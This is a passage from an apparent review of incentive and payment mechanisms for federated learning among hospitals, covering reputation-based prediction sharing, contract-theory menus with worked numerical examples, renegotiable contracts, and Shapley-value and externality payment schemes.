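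The same researchers also studied federations without a server. *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) describes a protocol for fewer than ten clients, who exchange predictions rather than model weights. A client sends encrypted examples to its partners. The partners, who cannot read the examples, run their models on them and return encrypted results. The client then trains its model to fit both its own labels and its partners' predictions.

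Each client compares the direction in which its own labels would adjust its model with the direction in which a partner's predictions would adjust it. It converts the degree of agreement into a reputation score for that partner. In most rounds, it shares its predictions with the partner with a probability equal to that score, but at regular intervals it shares them with all clients to update the scores. A client with a low score learns from fewer predictions, so its model improves less.

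Tastan and colleagues reject the correlation measure with an example. Two clients reach 60% and 80% accuracy alone, and 70% and 70.1% after training together. The correlation is perfect, yet the weaker client gains ten points and the stronger one loses 9.9. The stronger client could go back to its own model, but then it would gain nothing.

The CYCle paper proposes to make the clients' average gain μ as large as possible and the standard deviation ν of their gains as small as possible. By a standard inequality, the probability that a client gains nothing or loses is at most 1/(1 + (μ/ν)²). If the average gain is six points and the standard deviation is three, this probability is at most 20%. The paper proves that CYCle beats federated averaging in a simple two-client problem when the clients' data differ greatly. It also reports gains for all participants in experiments with very uneven data.

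A small spread means that all members gain about the same, whatever they contribute. The measure is therefore close to EAGLE's goal of similar loss gaps and hardly reflects reward for contribution, even though CYCle uses reputations to decide who receives help.

### Patients at poorer hospitals

One objection to using any scheme that grades models by contribution in medicine is that it harms patients at hospitals with little data. If such a hospital gets a model with 65% accuracy when one with 85% exists, its patients get 20 more wrong predictions in every hundred, although copying the better model would cost nothing. These hospitals may also have the fewest specialists to catch the errors.

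Defenders can reply that the patients are still better off than without a federation, since their hospital would have reached only 60% alone. This is a good argument if the large hospital would otherwise stay out. But in the example the large hospital gets 85% whether its neighbour gets 65% or 85%, so it has a reason to insist on the difference only if the two compete or if the difference makes the neighbour label more scans.

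Accuracy shaping is a better answer because everyone receives the full model at equilibrium. But the theory assumes that a hospital can label as many scans as it wants at a constant cost. In the ten-hospital example, a hospital with enough staff to label only 50 scans would get a model trained on just those 50, with an accuracy of 0.67, while the others would get about 0.91. The rule would give the poorest hospital no benefit from the federation. A server could lower the threshold for hospitals with few staff, but only if it could distinguish them from hospitals that are unwilling to label more.

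The graded schemes allow a federation to be more lenient. Lowering ρ in the scheme by Sim and colleagues raises every weaker member's reward without reducing the strongest member's, which is always the best model. They suggest that members may agree to a low ρ before they know who will contribute most. In CGSV, a federation can guarantee every client a minimum share of each update. If the lowest score is 0.05, guaranteeing half the update requires a β of about 11, far above the values its developers tested.

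Rewards can also let poorer members catch up. In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed that existing schemes for fair rewards make the rich richer, which discourages members with fewer resources from taking part. Their method estimates each member's contribution and gives rewards that reflect it, but the differences shrink over time until the members are almost equal. In tests on two kinds of learning from a continuing stream of data, it was fairer and learned better than earlier methods, and remained competitive on equality.

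For hospitals, this would make the reward earlier access, with a large hospital getting the best model first and the others getting it later. That is easier to defend than a permanent gap, although patients treated at the other hospitals in the meantime would still be treated using a weaker model. A network that will not accept even a delay has to reward its contributors with something other than accuracy, such as money or scientific credit.

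## Contracts for participants whose costs and data are hidden

A federation that pays its members in money must decide how much to offer, usually without knowing what the work costs them. A hospital knows how many scans its radiologists can label in a day and how carefully they work, but the server lacks this information. If the server asks, a hospital with low costs has an incentive to overstate them. *Contract theory*, a branch of economics, studies agreements between parties who know different things. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe it as the most common approach in federations with a central server, where the server acts as the employer and the clients as employees.

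### Hidden type and hidden effort

*Adverse selection* arises because each client knows its *type*, such as its cost per scan or the quality of its data, before it signs a contract, and the server does not. If a server offers every hospital a flat €10,000 to join, the hospitals most likely to accept are those that would spend little on taking part, and some of them would spend little because they have few scans or label them badly.

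*Moral hazard* comes from what a client does after it signs the contract. A hospital that has promised 500 careful labels can rush them, or train for two passes over its data instead of ten, and the server receives only the resulting weights.

*Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) considers a firm that pays a provider to collect data and train a model. The firm cannot see how much data the provider collected, and it does not know how accurate any model could be on the task. If the model turns out to be 70% accurate, it is hard to tell whether the provider collected too little data or the task is hard.

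### A menu of two contracts

The usual remedy for adverse selection is for the server to offer a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of work and a payment, and let every client choose one. If the server designs the menu well, each client's choice reveals its type.

Suppose a server wants hospitals to label scans. If a hospital labels e hundred scans, they are worth 6e thousand euros to the server. Half the hospitals are low-cost and spend e²/2 thousand euros on the labeling, while the other half are high-cost and spend e² thousand. Costs rise faster than the number of scans because a hospital uses its spare staff first and then pays overtime. The server knows that half the hospitals are low-cost, but it cannot tell which ones.

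If it could tell low-cost hospitals from high-cost ones, it would ask a low-cost hospital for 6 (the point where 6e − e²/2 is largest) and pay it 18, exactly the hospital's cost. It would ask a high-cost hospital for 3 and pay 9. Its average profit would be 13.5.

When the server cannot tell the hospitals apart, this pair of offers fails. A low-cost hospital that takes the smaller contract spends 4.5 and receives 9, so it gains 4.5, whereas it gains nothing from the contract meant for it. The server could raise the pay for the larger contract to 22.5, which would make the low-cost hospital indifferent between the two. Contract theorists assume that an indifferent client takes the contract meant for it. The server's average profit would then be 11.25.

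The server does better if it also shrinks the smaller contract. Suppose that contract asks for x and pays x², the high-cost hospital's cost. A low-cost hospital could take it and keep x²/2, so the server must leave it at least that much on the larger contract. This surplus is the *information rent*, which the server pays only because it cannot observe types. The server's average profit is

½ × (18 − x²/2) + ½ × (6x − x²),

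which is largest when x is 2. The best menu is therefore an effort of 6 for 20 and an effort of 2 for 4. The information rent is 2, and the server's average profit is 12.

The server accepts too little work from high-cost hospitals. Raising each one's effort from 2 to 3 would bring in 6 and cost 5, but it would also raise the rent of every low-cost hospital (its payment above cost) from 2 to 4.5.

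### The constraints, and how they shrink

Now suppose there are several types, numbered from the highest cost to the lowest, so that type 1 is the least efficient. Type i would spend C_i(e) on effort e, and its contract asks for effort e_i and pays R_i. A menu works if it meets two sets of constraints:

- *participation* (individual rationality): R_i − C_i(e_i) ≥ 0 for every type i;
- *truthful choice* (incentive compatibility): R_i − C_i(e_i) ≥ R_j − C_i(e_j) for every pair of types i and j.

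The server needs to offer only one contract per type. By a theorem called the revelation principle, a menu from which each type picks the contract designed for it can achieve anything a more elaborate scheme could.

With ten types there are 10 participation constraints and 90 truthful-choice constraints. Most are redundant if extra effort always costs a more efficient type less. *Asynchronous Federated Learning with Incentive Mechanism Based on Contract Theory* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the clearer proofs of this.

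1. Efforts rise with type. Take the constraint that stops type i from choosing contract j and add the one that stops type j from choosing contract i. The payments cancel. In the example this leaves ½ × (e_low² − e_high²) ≥ 0, where e_low and e_high are the efforts of the low-cost and high-cost hospitals, so the low-cost hospital must do at least as much work. More work must also bring more pay, or nobody would choose it.
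2. Only the lowest type's participation constraint binds. Every other type could take the lowest type's contract and do the work more cheaply, so if type 1 is willing to join, so is everyone else. The server then cuts all payments by the same amount until type 1 just breaks even.
3. Only neighbouring types matter. If the step from contract 1 to contract 2 is worth the extra effort for type 2, it is also worth it for type 3, which does the extra work more cheaply. So if type 3 prefers its own contract to contract 2, it also prefers it to contract 1.
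4. The server lowers each payment until each type is indifferent between its own contract and the one below. No type then wants the contract above, because the extra pay only just covers the extra effort for the more efficient type it was designed for.

These steps give the payments directly:

R_n = C_1(e_1) + Σ [ C_i(e_i) − C_i(e_{i−1}) ],

where the sum runs over types i from 2 to n. In the example, the low-cost hospital gets 4 + (18 − 2) = 20. The server has only the efforts left to choose. If the most profitable efforts do not rise with type, it adjusts them, in effect giving neighbouring types the same contract.

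Rents accumulate from the highest-cost type to the lowest. If a third of hospitals have costs of e², a third e²/2 and a third e²/4, the best menu offers payments of 2.25 for e = 1.5, 9.125 for e = 4 and 41.125 for e = 12. The three types' rents are then 0, 1.125 and 5.125, respectively.

*Stochastic Coded Federated Learning* (2022) applies the same rule to privacy instead of work, paying devices for the amount they give up. If three devices value a unit of privacy at 1, 2 and 3 and give up 10, 5 and 2 units, the rule pays them 17, 12 and 6. The device that values privacy least gives up privacy it values at 10, so it keeps a rent of 7.

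### Does the menu pay hospitals fairly?

The simplest alternative to a menu is to pay every hospital the same price per hundred scans. At a price of p, a low-cost hospital labels p hundred scans and a high-cost one labels p/2 hundred, so the server's average profit is 0.75 × p × (6 − p), which is largest when p is 3. The table gives the low-cost hospital's figure first in each pair.

| Scheme | Effort | Pay | Pay per hundred scans | Surplus after costs | Server's average profit |
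|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server knows the costs | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 13.5 |
| Best menu | 6 and 2 | 20 and 4 | 3.33 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 12 |
| Single price of 3 | 3 and 1.5 | 9 and 4.5 | 3 and 3 | 4.5 and 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Single price of 4 | 4 and 2 | 16 and 8 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 4 | 6 |
| Single price of 6 | 6 and 3 | 36 and 18 | 6 and 6 | 18 and 9 | 0 |

Compared with the best single price, the menu raises the server's average profit from 6.75 to 12 and lowers average client surplus from 3.375 to 1.

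The menu fails the strictest of the three tests of proportional reward described earlier, equal reward per unit of contribution, because contributions are in a ratio of 3 to 1 and pay is in a ratio of 5 to 1. It passes the weakest, more reward for more contribution, as every workable menu must because of step 1. The correlation between contribution and pay is 1, but only because two points always lie on a straight line. With three types, the correlation is still 0.998, although the most efficient hospital gets more than twice as much per hundred scans as the least efficient.

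A single price passes all three tests, and so does the scheme in the first row, where the server knows every cost and leaves every hospital with no gain. The tests compare pay with contributions but not with costs, so a server can pass them while keeping the whole gain.

A server with a fixed budget gets less effort from a fair single price than from the menu. The menu and a single price of 4 both cost the server an average of 12 per hospital, but the average effort is 4 under the menu and 3 under the single price. The high-cost hospital labels 200 scans under both, but receives twice as much for them under the single price.

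A health ministry that cared about total benefit could pay 6 per hundred scans, which would bring efforts to the social optimum and make pay per scan equal. The ministry would spend 27 per hospital and keep nothing, which may be acceptable if it values the hospitals' surplus as much as its own. So the conflict between fairness and incentives here arises because the server's operator wants to get the work cheaply and doesn't know the hospitals' costs.

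### Contracts for data quality

*Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents an early contract of this kind for phones and other devices. The hidden type is the quality of a device's data, and the contract specifies its processor speed. Better data need fewer passes of local training, so a device of type θ uses energy proportional to f²/θ at processor speed f. For types 1 and 2, this gives the cost curves of the example, e² and e²/2.

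The team simulated 100 devices holding images of handwritten digits, with ten equally likely types. Devices of types 2, 4, 6 and 8 each did best with the contract meant for them, and none lost by taking part. The server's profit rose with the number of types, because it could tailor its offers more closely. Profit fell when the team lowered the accuracy of the best local data from 98% to 78%.

The menu was also more profitable than a Stackelberg game, in which the server first announces its reward and the devices then choose their effort. Kang and colleagues explain that a server with no competitors extracts more from the data owners through a limited menu. The table shows the same transfer from clients to server.

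### Several hidden traits at once

A hospital may label data cheaply but have a slow connection. *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* (2023) summarises a contract that Ding, Fang and Huang designed for clients that differ in both training cost and communication delay. They combine the two traits into one score that ranks clients by how much the server prefers them, then apply the standard method. They repeat the analysis for three levels of server knowledge, from knowing every client's type to knowing very little.

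Other papers make similar simplifications. Tu and colleagues describe a contract for drones whose costs of flying to the site, sensing, computing and transmitting are all hidden. It merges sensing and computing into one type and, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021), adds a fixed compensation for the other two costs. *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023) condenses clients' differences into several one-dimensional measures, which guide the choice of rewards and data sizes.

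A single score works only if it ranks clients in the same order for every contract on the menu. Fixed costs can break that order. Suppose the low-cost hospital must also spend 5 on lawyers and firewalls before it starts, and the high-cost one spends nothing on them. For 200 scans, the low-cost hospital spends 7 in total and the high-cost one 4. For 600 scans, they spend 23 and 36. Neither hospital has the lower cost for every contract, and the menu that pays 20 for 600 scans would lose the low-cost hospital, which that contract was designed to attract. The Nordic and Baltic network found that most of its budget went on such overheads, so this may be the normal case for hospitals.

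### Hospitals that could train a model alone

The contracts described so far assume that clients want only the pay and earn nothing if they stay out. In *Paid with Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare each contract with the most a party could earn by training its own model, and their contracts reward parties with models of varying accuracy.

Because an efficient hospital also does better on its own, a realistic outside option can change which participation constraint binds. Suppose the low-cost hospital in the example could earn 3 by itself and the high-cost one nothing. The menu leaves the low-cost hospital with only 2, so it would stay out unless the server raised its payment from 20 to 21. Since the low-cost hospital then keeps 3, the smaller contract can grow to about 2.45, for a payment of 6, before that hospital would prefer it. The server's average profit falls only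 slightly, to about 11.8, and the high-cost hospital does more work for no gain.

When the coordinator knows every party's cost, Wang and colleagues prove that the best plan is to give everyone the best model and require as much data from each party as it will provide without leaving. As in accuracy shaping, the parties' whole gain goes into extra data. Bigger contributors do end up with higher profits, as the paper notes, but each party earns exactly what it would have earned alone, so the plan rewards nobody for joining.

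When costs are private, the coordinator knows the number of parties but not how many are of each type, so it cannot predict how accurate the joint model will be. A contract therefore specifies how much data a party must supply and the model accuracy it will receive under each possible mix of types. Without a contract, the parties may all contribute nothing, or there may be no equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues note that because copying a model takes almost no resources, the coordinator will be tempted to give weaker parties a good one, as long as this does not lead stronger parties to cheat. Preventing cheating is therefore a second reason to give some parties a less accurate model, apart from what they deserve. If a clinic could get the best model by contributing 50 scans, a teaching hospital might pose as a clinic. To prevent this, the coordinator would give the clinic a worse model to use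 on its patients.

### Paying more for early rounds

Poor data in the early rounds of training, known as *critical learning periods*, can do lasting damage to a model. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Carpe Diem* that a server should pay more for early work. Their mechanism, R3T, offers contracts that specify effort, joining time and reward. The reward is a salary plus a bonus of θ × h(t) × e, where θ is the client's type, e is its effort and t is the round. During the critical period, h(t) = 1 + ϑ/ln(2t), and afterwards it is 1. If the coefficient ϑ is 1, h(t) starts at 2.44 and falls to 1.33 by the tenth round. The server detects the end of the period from the size of the clients' gradients, which measure how strongly the data are still changing the model.

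Clients choose effort in proportion to the multiplier, so efficient clients join early and work hardest in the early rounds. In a simulation with 15 clients and 25 rounds, of which the first ten were critical, the server's utility was 7.2% higher than under a contract that ignored time and 23.1% higher than under a single price per unit of effort. As in the worked example, clients were best off under the single price.

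The team also trained real networks on photographs and pictures of clothing divided among ten simulated clients. R3T reached its target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with about 61 for a conventional scheme. In this test, the clients with the most data join early because the team assumes they respond rationally to the contract. The result supports the value of having good data early, but it provides little evidence that the contract would attract that data.

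Some of the modelling is hard to accept. The team sets a client's time cost at three times its salary, so a higher salary leaves the client worse off. In the derivation, a client that takes another type's contract still earns a bonus at its own rate, but the server could not calculate that bonus because the rate is hidden from it.

In the simulations, a server with a budget of 60 does better when it knows every client's type, with a total utility of about 375 against 312. With a budget of 30, the informed server does worse, at 266 against 311. Extra information cannot hurt a server that uses it optimally, because the server could always ignore it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the informed server spends its budget greedily on the best clients, which means that the contract they call optimal is not optimal at low budgets.

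### Renegotiating as the server learns

A contract signed at the start can go out of date if a hospital loses staff or turns out to have fewer scans than the server expected. RC-TIM, the mechanism in Tan, Tang and Yu (2025), *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, lets the server revise the contract partway through training. The server initially treats ten client types as equally likely. After 25 of 50 rounds, it uses Bayes' theorem to update its estimate of each client's type from what it has observed, and it offers new terms. A client that refuses them keeps its old contract.

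The average gain in utility over four rival methods is up to 45.76% in the abstract but up to 32% in the introduction. The results table shows that both figures come from one image dataset, CIFAR-10. The 45.76% gain is from the test in which clients held different mixes of images, and the 32% gain is from the test in which their mixes were the same. Over all three datasets and both conditions, the average gain is about 22%.

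Even that overstates the benefit of renegotiation, because three of the competing methods are not contracts. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary contract that stays the same for all 50 rounds.

| Dataset | Mix of data across clients | Fixed contract | RC-TIM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Same | 76.76 | 77.20 | 0.6% |
| MNIST (digits) | Different | 70.20 | 73.37 | 4.5% |
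| EMNIST (characters) | Same | 77.16 | 79.20 | 2.6% |
| EMNIST (characters) | Different | 58.66 | 59.29 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Same | 34.67 | 44.48 | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Different | 38.70 | 43.18 | 11.6% |

The average gain is about 8%, and most of it comes from CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the fixed contract did better when clients had different mixes of data than when their mixes were identical. Different mixes are normally harder, so the result with identical mixes may have been a bad run. The table gives one figure per test and no measure of spread.

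Renegotiation also gives clients a reason to hide their types. Suppose the server in the worked example offers its menu for each half of the training. A low-cost hospital that chooses honestly keeps 2 in each half, for a total of 4. If it takes the smaller contract in the first half, it still keeps 2, but the server then believes it is a high-cost hospital and has no reason to hold the hospital's effort down. The server therefore offers a payment of 9 for an effort of 3, which both sides would prefer if the belief were true. The hospital keeps 4.5 in the second half and 6.5 overall. Tan and colleagues require truthful choice for only one contract at a time, so their constraints do not rule this out.

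### What "fair" means when contracts claim it

Nguyen and colleagues call R3T fair because clients of higher types, who put in more effort, receive higher rewards. Every menu that satisfies the truthful-choice constraints has this property, including the one that paid 5 to 1 for contributions of 3 to 1, so calling such a contract fair adds nothing to calling it workable. Wang and colleagues suggest a more demanding standard, in which a coordinator could tighten the participation constraints so that bigger contributors gain more from joining. This would make fairness a requirement of the contract, but would somewhat reduce the data contributed.

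Fairness can also concern when clients are paid. A server with a limited budget may pay in instalments while it waits for the model to earn revenue. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* describes two standards for such payments. Regret distribution fairness accounts for how long each client has waited, and expectation fairness requires the server to reduce clients' outstanding claims as evenly as possible. Other contracts deal with clients that misreport how their models treat demographic groups.

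*Fairness-Aware Multi-Server Federated Learning Task Delegation over Wireless Networks* (Gao, Ren and Yu, 2024) is about fairness between servers. In its setting, a company hands out training tasks to ten servers, each of which recruits mobile clients in its own area. The method, FAMuS, keeps a score for each server. The score falls when the server gets a task and rises when it doesn't, faster if its past work was good. Servers with high scores take priority unless the cost is too great. Gao, Ren and Yu measure fairness with Jain's index, applied to each server's number of tasks divided by the quality of its service.

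FAMuS scored between 0.895 and 0.900 on this index, compared with 0.889 to 0.894 for the fairest alternative, which gave servers equal chances. Random delegation scored about 0.87, so the methods differ little on this index. FAMuS cost an average of 27% less than the cheapest rival, but the difference ranged from 76% less in one test to 11% more in another.

Gao and colleagues prove that the best contract recruits only clients of the lowest-cost type and pays them exactly their cost, so no client profits. All other clients stay out and receive nothing. They are excluded partly because clients can only join or stay out, so a server cannot offer them a smaller task. A hospital network that adopted such a contract would share work evenly between its coordinators while excluding every hospital except those with the lowest costs.

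### Checking the work

A menu of contracts deals with hidden types, but the server must still be able to see whether a client has done the work. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the server blacklists a device that fails or misbehaves and withholds its payment. Nguyen and colleagues record each client's contract, the amount of data it declares and a digital fingerprint of its model on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter. This record can prove that a hospital submitted a model, but not that it labelled the scans carefully.

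*A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses hidden types and hidden effort together. A client pays a registration fee, trains, and submits its model, which the server tests on its own data. The client gets a reward if the model reaches the accuracy in the contract, and otherwise forfeits the fee. The chance of passing is θ × e, where θ measures how well the client's data cover the range of possible cases and e is its effort, between 0 and 1. Since effort costs (c/2) × e², a client offered a reward R does best with an effort of θR/c.

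The team concludes that the reward should equal the server's whole revenue from a model that passes, so that the client gains the full value of its effort and the server earns its money from the fees. This is right only for the highest type. The server should offer lower types less, for the same reason that it shrank the smaller contract in the worked example. Under the team's settings, the lowest type's reward should be about 10% below the full revenue.

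Those settings also imply large risks for weak clients. The lowest of the ten types has a θ of 0.79 and an optimal effort of 0.279, so it passes only 22% of the time, while the highest passes 78% of the time. A small hospital of the lowest type would lose its fee nearly four times in five, even if it did exactly what the contract intended. The reward makes up for these losses on average, but a hospital with little money cannot absorb a long run of them.

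The test is another weakness. The simulated clients' models were 93% accurate on local data but only 46% accurate on the server's, because the server's data covered cases that clients had never seen. The team therefore set the pass marks at 23% to 41%, where random guessing would score about 10%. A hospital with unusual patients could work hard and still fail the test.

Under a linear contract, the server pays the provider in proportion to its model's measured accuracy. A provider that cares only about its average payoff responds to expected accuracy, so a noisy test gives it the same incentive as a precise one, and even one test case is enough. A large test set would defeat the purpose of the contract, because the server could train its own model on it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the right linear contract secures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the server could get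 if it could see the provider's costs and data.

For example, suppose accuracy follows the curve from the previous section, 0.95 − 2/√m for m scans, and a hospital spends 0.001 per scan. A server that could see the hospital's work would ask for 100 scans and be left with 0.65. Under the linear contract, the server pays the hospital about 0.30 if the hospital's model gets one test case right and nothing otherwise. The hospital labels 44 scans, its model is right 65% of the time, and the server is left with 0.46 on average, or 70% of what it would keep if it could see the hospital's work. The hospital keeps about 0.15 after costs.

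Few hospitals would risk a year's labelling on the result of one test case, but a larger test set reduces that risk without changing the incentive. The guarantee covers only a server and a single provider, which is a harder problem. In a federation, the server would have to test every hospital's model separately, and secure aggregation prevents this.

### Where the types come from

All these menus require the server to know the possible types and how common each one is. Kang and colleagues assume that the server learns these probabilities from past observations, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that it uses market research or surveys. *Trade Privacy for Utility* (2023) criticises earlier contracts for relying on this prior knowledge.

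Misjudging the share of low-cost hospitals does limited damage, because that share does not enter the participation or truthful-choice constraints. If only a tenth of hospitals in the worked example were low-cost, the menu designed for even odds would earn the server 8.8 on average, compared with 9.5 for the best menu. Misjudging costs is more serious. The menu pays the high-cost hospital exactly its expected cost, so if the hospital really spends 1.2e² instead of e², it turns down the contract and the server's average profit falls from 12 to 8. Under a single price of 3, the same hospital labels a little less, and profit falls only from 6.75 to about 6.4. A cautious server would therefore pay somewhat more than the formula gives.

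Hospitals would also have little data for estimating participants' types. A phone company can estimate types from thousands of devices, but a consortium of twelve hospitals with ten types has about one member of each. Finer contract menus raise the server's profit in simulations, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that they may reveal each client's capabilities precisely, which could be a problem in healthcare.

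The example also gives every hundred scans the same value, whoever labels them. In the earlier section on measuring contribution, hospitals A and B each contributed 20 points of accuracy, but the other hospital could have supplied 16 of them. A server that offered each hospital a contract based on that hospital's own data would pay twice for much of the same information.

### Clients that follow the formula

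Kang, Tian, Nguyen, Tan and Gao and their colleagues all ran their experiments on simulated clients, and the experiments that give a number used between 10 and 500. Each simulated client knows its own costs exactly and picks the contract with the highest utility under its formula. Kang and colleagues' finding that every type they tested did best with its own contract therefore confirms that they solved the equations correctly, but does not show whether real participants would choose that way.

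The costs are mostly those of phones, such as processor cycles and radio transmission, which engineers can calculate from known formulas. A hospital's costs depend on how busy its radiologists are and how long its lawyers take, and it may not know them itself until the work is under way. A hospital that misjudges its costs can pick the wrong contract without meaning to deceive. Low-cost hospitals in the worked example are indifferent between the two contracts, so a slight overestimate of their costs would lead them to choose the smaller one, and the server would get 200 scans from each instead of 600.

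## Payments meant to be fair and to draw out data

In the contracts described so far, a server buys work from its clients as cheaply as it can, and a client's pay has little to do with what its data add to the model. The members of a federation, such as a group of hospitals, can also pay one another. Hospitals that contribute little then compensate those that contribute a lot, and the federation needs no outside money. Some payment rules try to match each hospital's benefit to its contribution, and others try to get the hospitals to label the amount of data that is best for the group.

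### Paying the difference between contribution and benefit

Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, propose payments that leave every client with a total benefit equal to its Shapley value. Client i receives

p_i = φ_i − a_i,

where a_i is the benefit that client i gets from the shared model and φ_i is its Shapley value. To calculate φ_i, the server values a group's data by the total benefit that those data would bring to all the clients, including clients outside the group. A negative payment is a fee.

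Suppose a model trained on S hundred scans is worth 1 − 1/(S + 1) to each of two hospitals. The large hospital labels 300 scans and the small one 100, so a model trained on all 400 is worth 0.80 to each, or 1.60 in total. A model trained on only the large hospital's scans would be worth 0.75 to each, or 1.50 in total, and one trained on only the small hospital's would be worth 1.00 in total. The large hospital therefore adds 1.50 if it joins first and 0.60 if it joins second, and its Shapley value is the average, 1.05. The small hospital adds 1.00 or 0.10, so its Shapley value is 0.55. Each hospital already gets 0.80 from the model, so the small one pays the large one 0.25 to bring both totals to their Shapley values.

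The payments sum to zero because Shapley values add up to the total benefit. A free-rider gains nothing, because its Shapley value is zero and it must pay the full value it gets from the model.

The payments also give the small hospital a much stronger reason to label scans. Without payments, going from 100 scans to 200 would raise its benefit by 0.03, but with them its Shapley value rises from 0.55 to 0.75, a gain six times as large.

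Murhekar and colleagues prove that their mechanism has Nash equilibria under mild conditions and give guarantees for accuracy, welfare and the total amount of data at those equilibria. Clients can reach an equilibrium by adjusting their contributions in turn to suit the others' choices. This requires concave benefits (each extra scan adds no more than the one before) and convex costs (each extra scan costs at least as much as the one before).

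The mechanism is called reciprocally fair. A mechanism's *reciprocity* is the lowest ratio of a client's benefit after payment to its Shapley value, across all clients and equilibria. Under this mechanism the ratio is 1 for every client. No mechanism whose payments sum to zero can do better, since giving one client more than its Shapley value means giving another less.

A hospital that is short of cash may prefer a weaker model to paying a fee. *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines money and model rewards in proportion to Shapley values, although the parties share only their models' predictions.

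### Why Shapley payments draw out too much data

The four identical hospitals in the first section have this benefit curve and a labelling cost of 0.04 per hundred scans. Shapley payments lead them to label well over the 900 scans that would be best for the group.

| Arrangement | Scans per hospital | Total scans | Benefit per hospital | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 400 | – | 0.80 | 0.64 |
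| Shared model, no payments | 100 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Social optimum | 225 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Shapley payments | 516 | 2,063 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The four hospitals do the same amount of work, so no money changes hands at the equilibrium. The prospect of payments still leads each one to label 516 scans. The model is better than under any other arrangement, but the extra labelling costs more than the improvement is worth, so the hospitals end up slightly worse off than they would be without the payment scheme.

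The hospitals label too many scans because the Shapley value averages what a hospital's scans would add if it joined the federation first, second, third or last. Each hospital labels scans until the cost of labelling more equals the resulting rise in its Shapley value. This happens when each has labelled 516 scans. Further scans are then worth 0.105 per hundred to the group if the hospital joins first, 0.031 if it joins second, 0.015 if third and 0.009 if last, and the average of 0.04 equals the cost. But all four hospitals are already in the federation, so further scans actually add only 0.009 per hundred, less than a quarter of what they cost.

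Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their model assumes linear costs and gives client i a benefit of 1 − (D_i + 1)^(−β), where β lies between 0 and 1 and D_i is the sum of all clients' contributions, each weighted by how useful that client's data are to client i. They consider interior equilibria, in which every client contributes something but less than its maximum.

1. At such an equilibrium, each client contributes until the rise in its Shapley value from a little more data equals the cost.
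2. At the social optimum, each client contributes until the rise in everyone's total benefit equals the cost.
3. The rise in a client's Shapley value is an average of the rises in total benefit that its data would bring in every possible group, from the client alone to the full federation.
4. Returns diminish, so a little more data is worth at least as much in a smaller group as in the full federation, and strictly more when the client is alone.
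5. The average is therefore always higher than the value in the full federation, and the conditions in steps 1 and 2 cannot both hold.

No interior equilibrium under Shapley payments is socially optimal, and at least one client always contributes more than it would at any optimum. If the clients are identical, their total contribution is also too high.

The theorem does not apply when hospitals run out of scans. If each of the four hospitals had only 200 scans, Shapley payments would lead them all to label every scan, which would also be the social optimum. The conflict disappears for members with small archives and cheap labelling.

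How much harm the extra data do depends on how quickly the model improves. In the example, β is 1. If β were 0.5, the model would improve more slowly and the payments would help a little. Each hospital would have a net benefit of 0.54 with Shapley payments, 0.53 without payments and 0.60 at the social optimum. As with accuracy shaping, the extra data may also be worth having if outsiders use the model. In the example, it would be enough for five more hospitals of the same kind to receive the model for free.

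An obvious fix is to credit each hospital only with what it adds when it joins last. Qi and Zhu (2024), in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*, find that these marginal-contribution payments lead to the most efficient equilibrium but don't balance the budget, while Shapley payments balance it but give clients an incentive to split their data between fake identities.

The four hospitals show how large the imbalance can be. With marginal-contribution payments they would label 900 scans in total, and the model would be worth 3.6 to them. If each labelled 225 scans, removing any one hospital's scans would reduce that value by only 0.116, so each would keep only that much. The server would collect the remaining 3.1, and each hospital would have 0.03 left after its labelling costs, compared with 0.64 if it worked alone. The server could return the money in sums fixed beforehand, but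 the total paid out would equal the model's value only if the hospitals behaved exactly as the server had forecast.

### Charging each client for the data it uses

The externality mechanism reaches the social optimum while balancing the budget. An *externality* is an effect of one party's choice on others, such as the improvement one hospital's scans bring to its partners' models. Economists designed the mechanism for public goods, and Alkarmi and colleagues adapt it to federated learning.

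The clients play a game with messages instead of simply choosing how much data to contribute.

1. Each client sends the server a message that proposes a contribution for every client and a price for every client's data.
2. A published formula turns the messages into contributions and payments. It ensures that no client can influence the prices that it faces itself.
3. At equilibrium, the price that client i pays for client j's data equals the value to client i of a little more of those data.

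For the four hospitals, the optimum is 900 scans, at which point another hundred would be worth 0.01 to each hospital. So each hospital pays 0.01 for every hundred scans the others label. For every hundred it labels itself, it receives 0.03, which is its cost of 0.04 minus the 0.01 it would have paid if another hospital had labelled them. Each hospital therefore pays a net 0.01 per hundred scans in the federation, whoever labels them. At that price, each wants a total of exactly 900 scans and is indifferent to how the others divide the work.

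In general, the payment to client i is

p_i = c_i s_i − v_i D_i,

where c_i is its cost per unit of data, s_i is its contribution and v_i is the value to it of one more unit of useful data at the optimum. The first term reimburses the client's costs, and the second is a charge for the data it uses. If each hospital labels 225 scans, both terms are 0.09 and nobody pays anything. If one hospital labels 600 scans and the others 100 each, the first receives 0.15 and each of the others pays 0.05. All four have a net benefit of 0.81 in either case.

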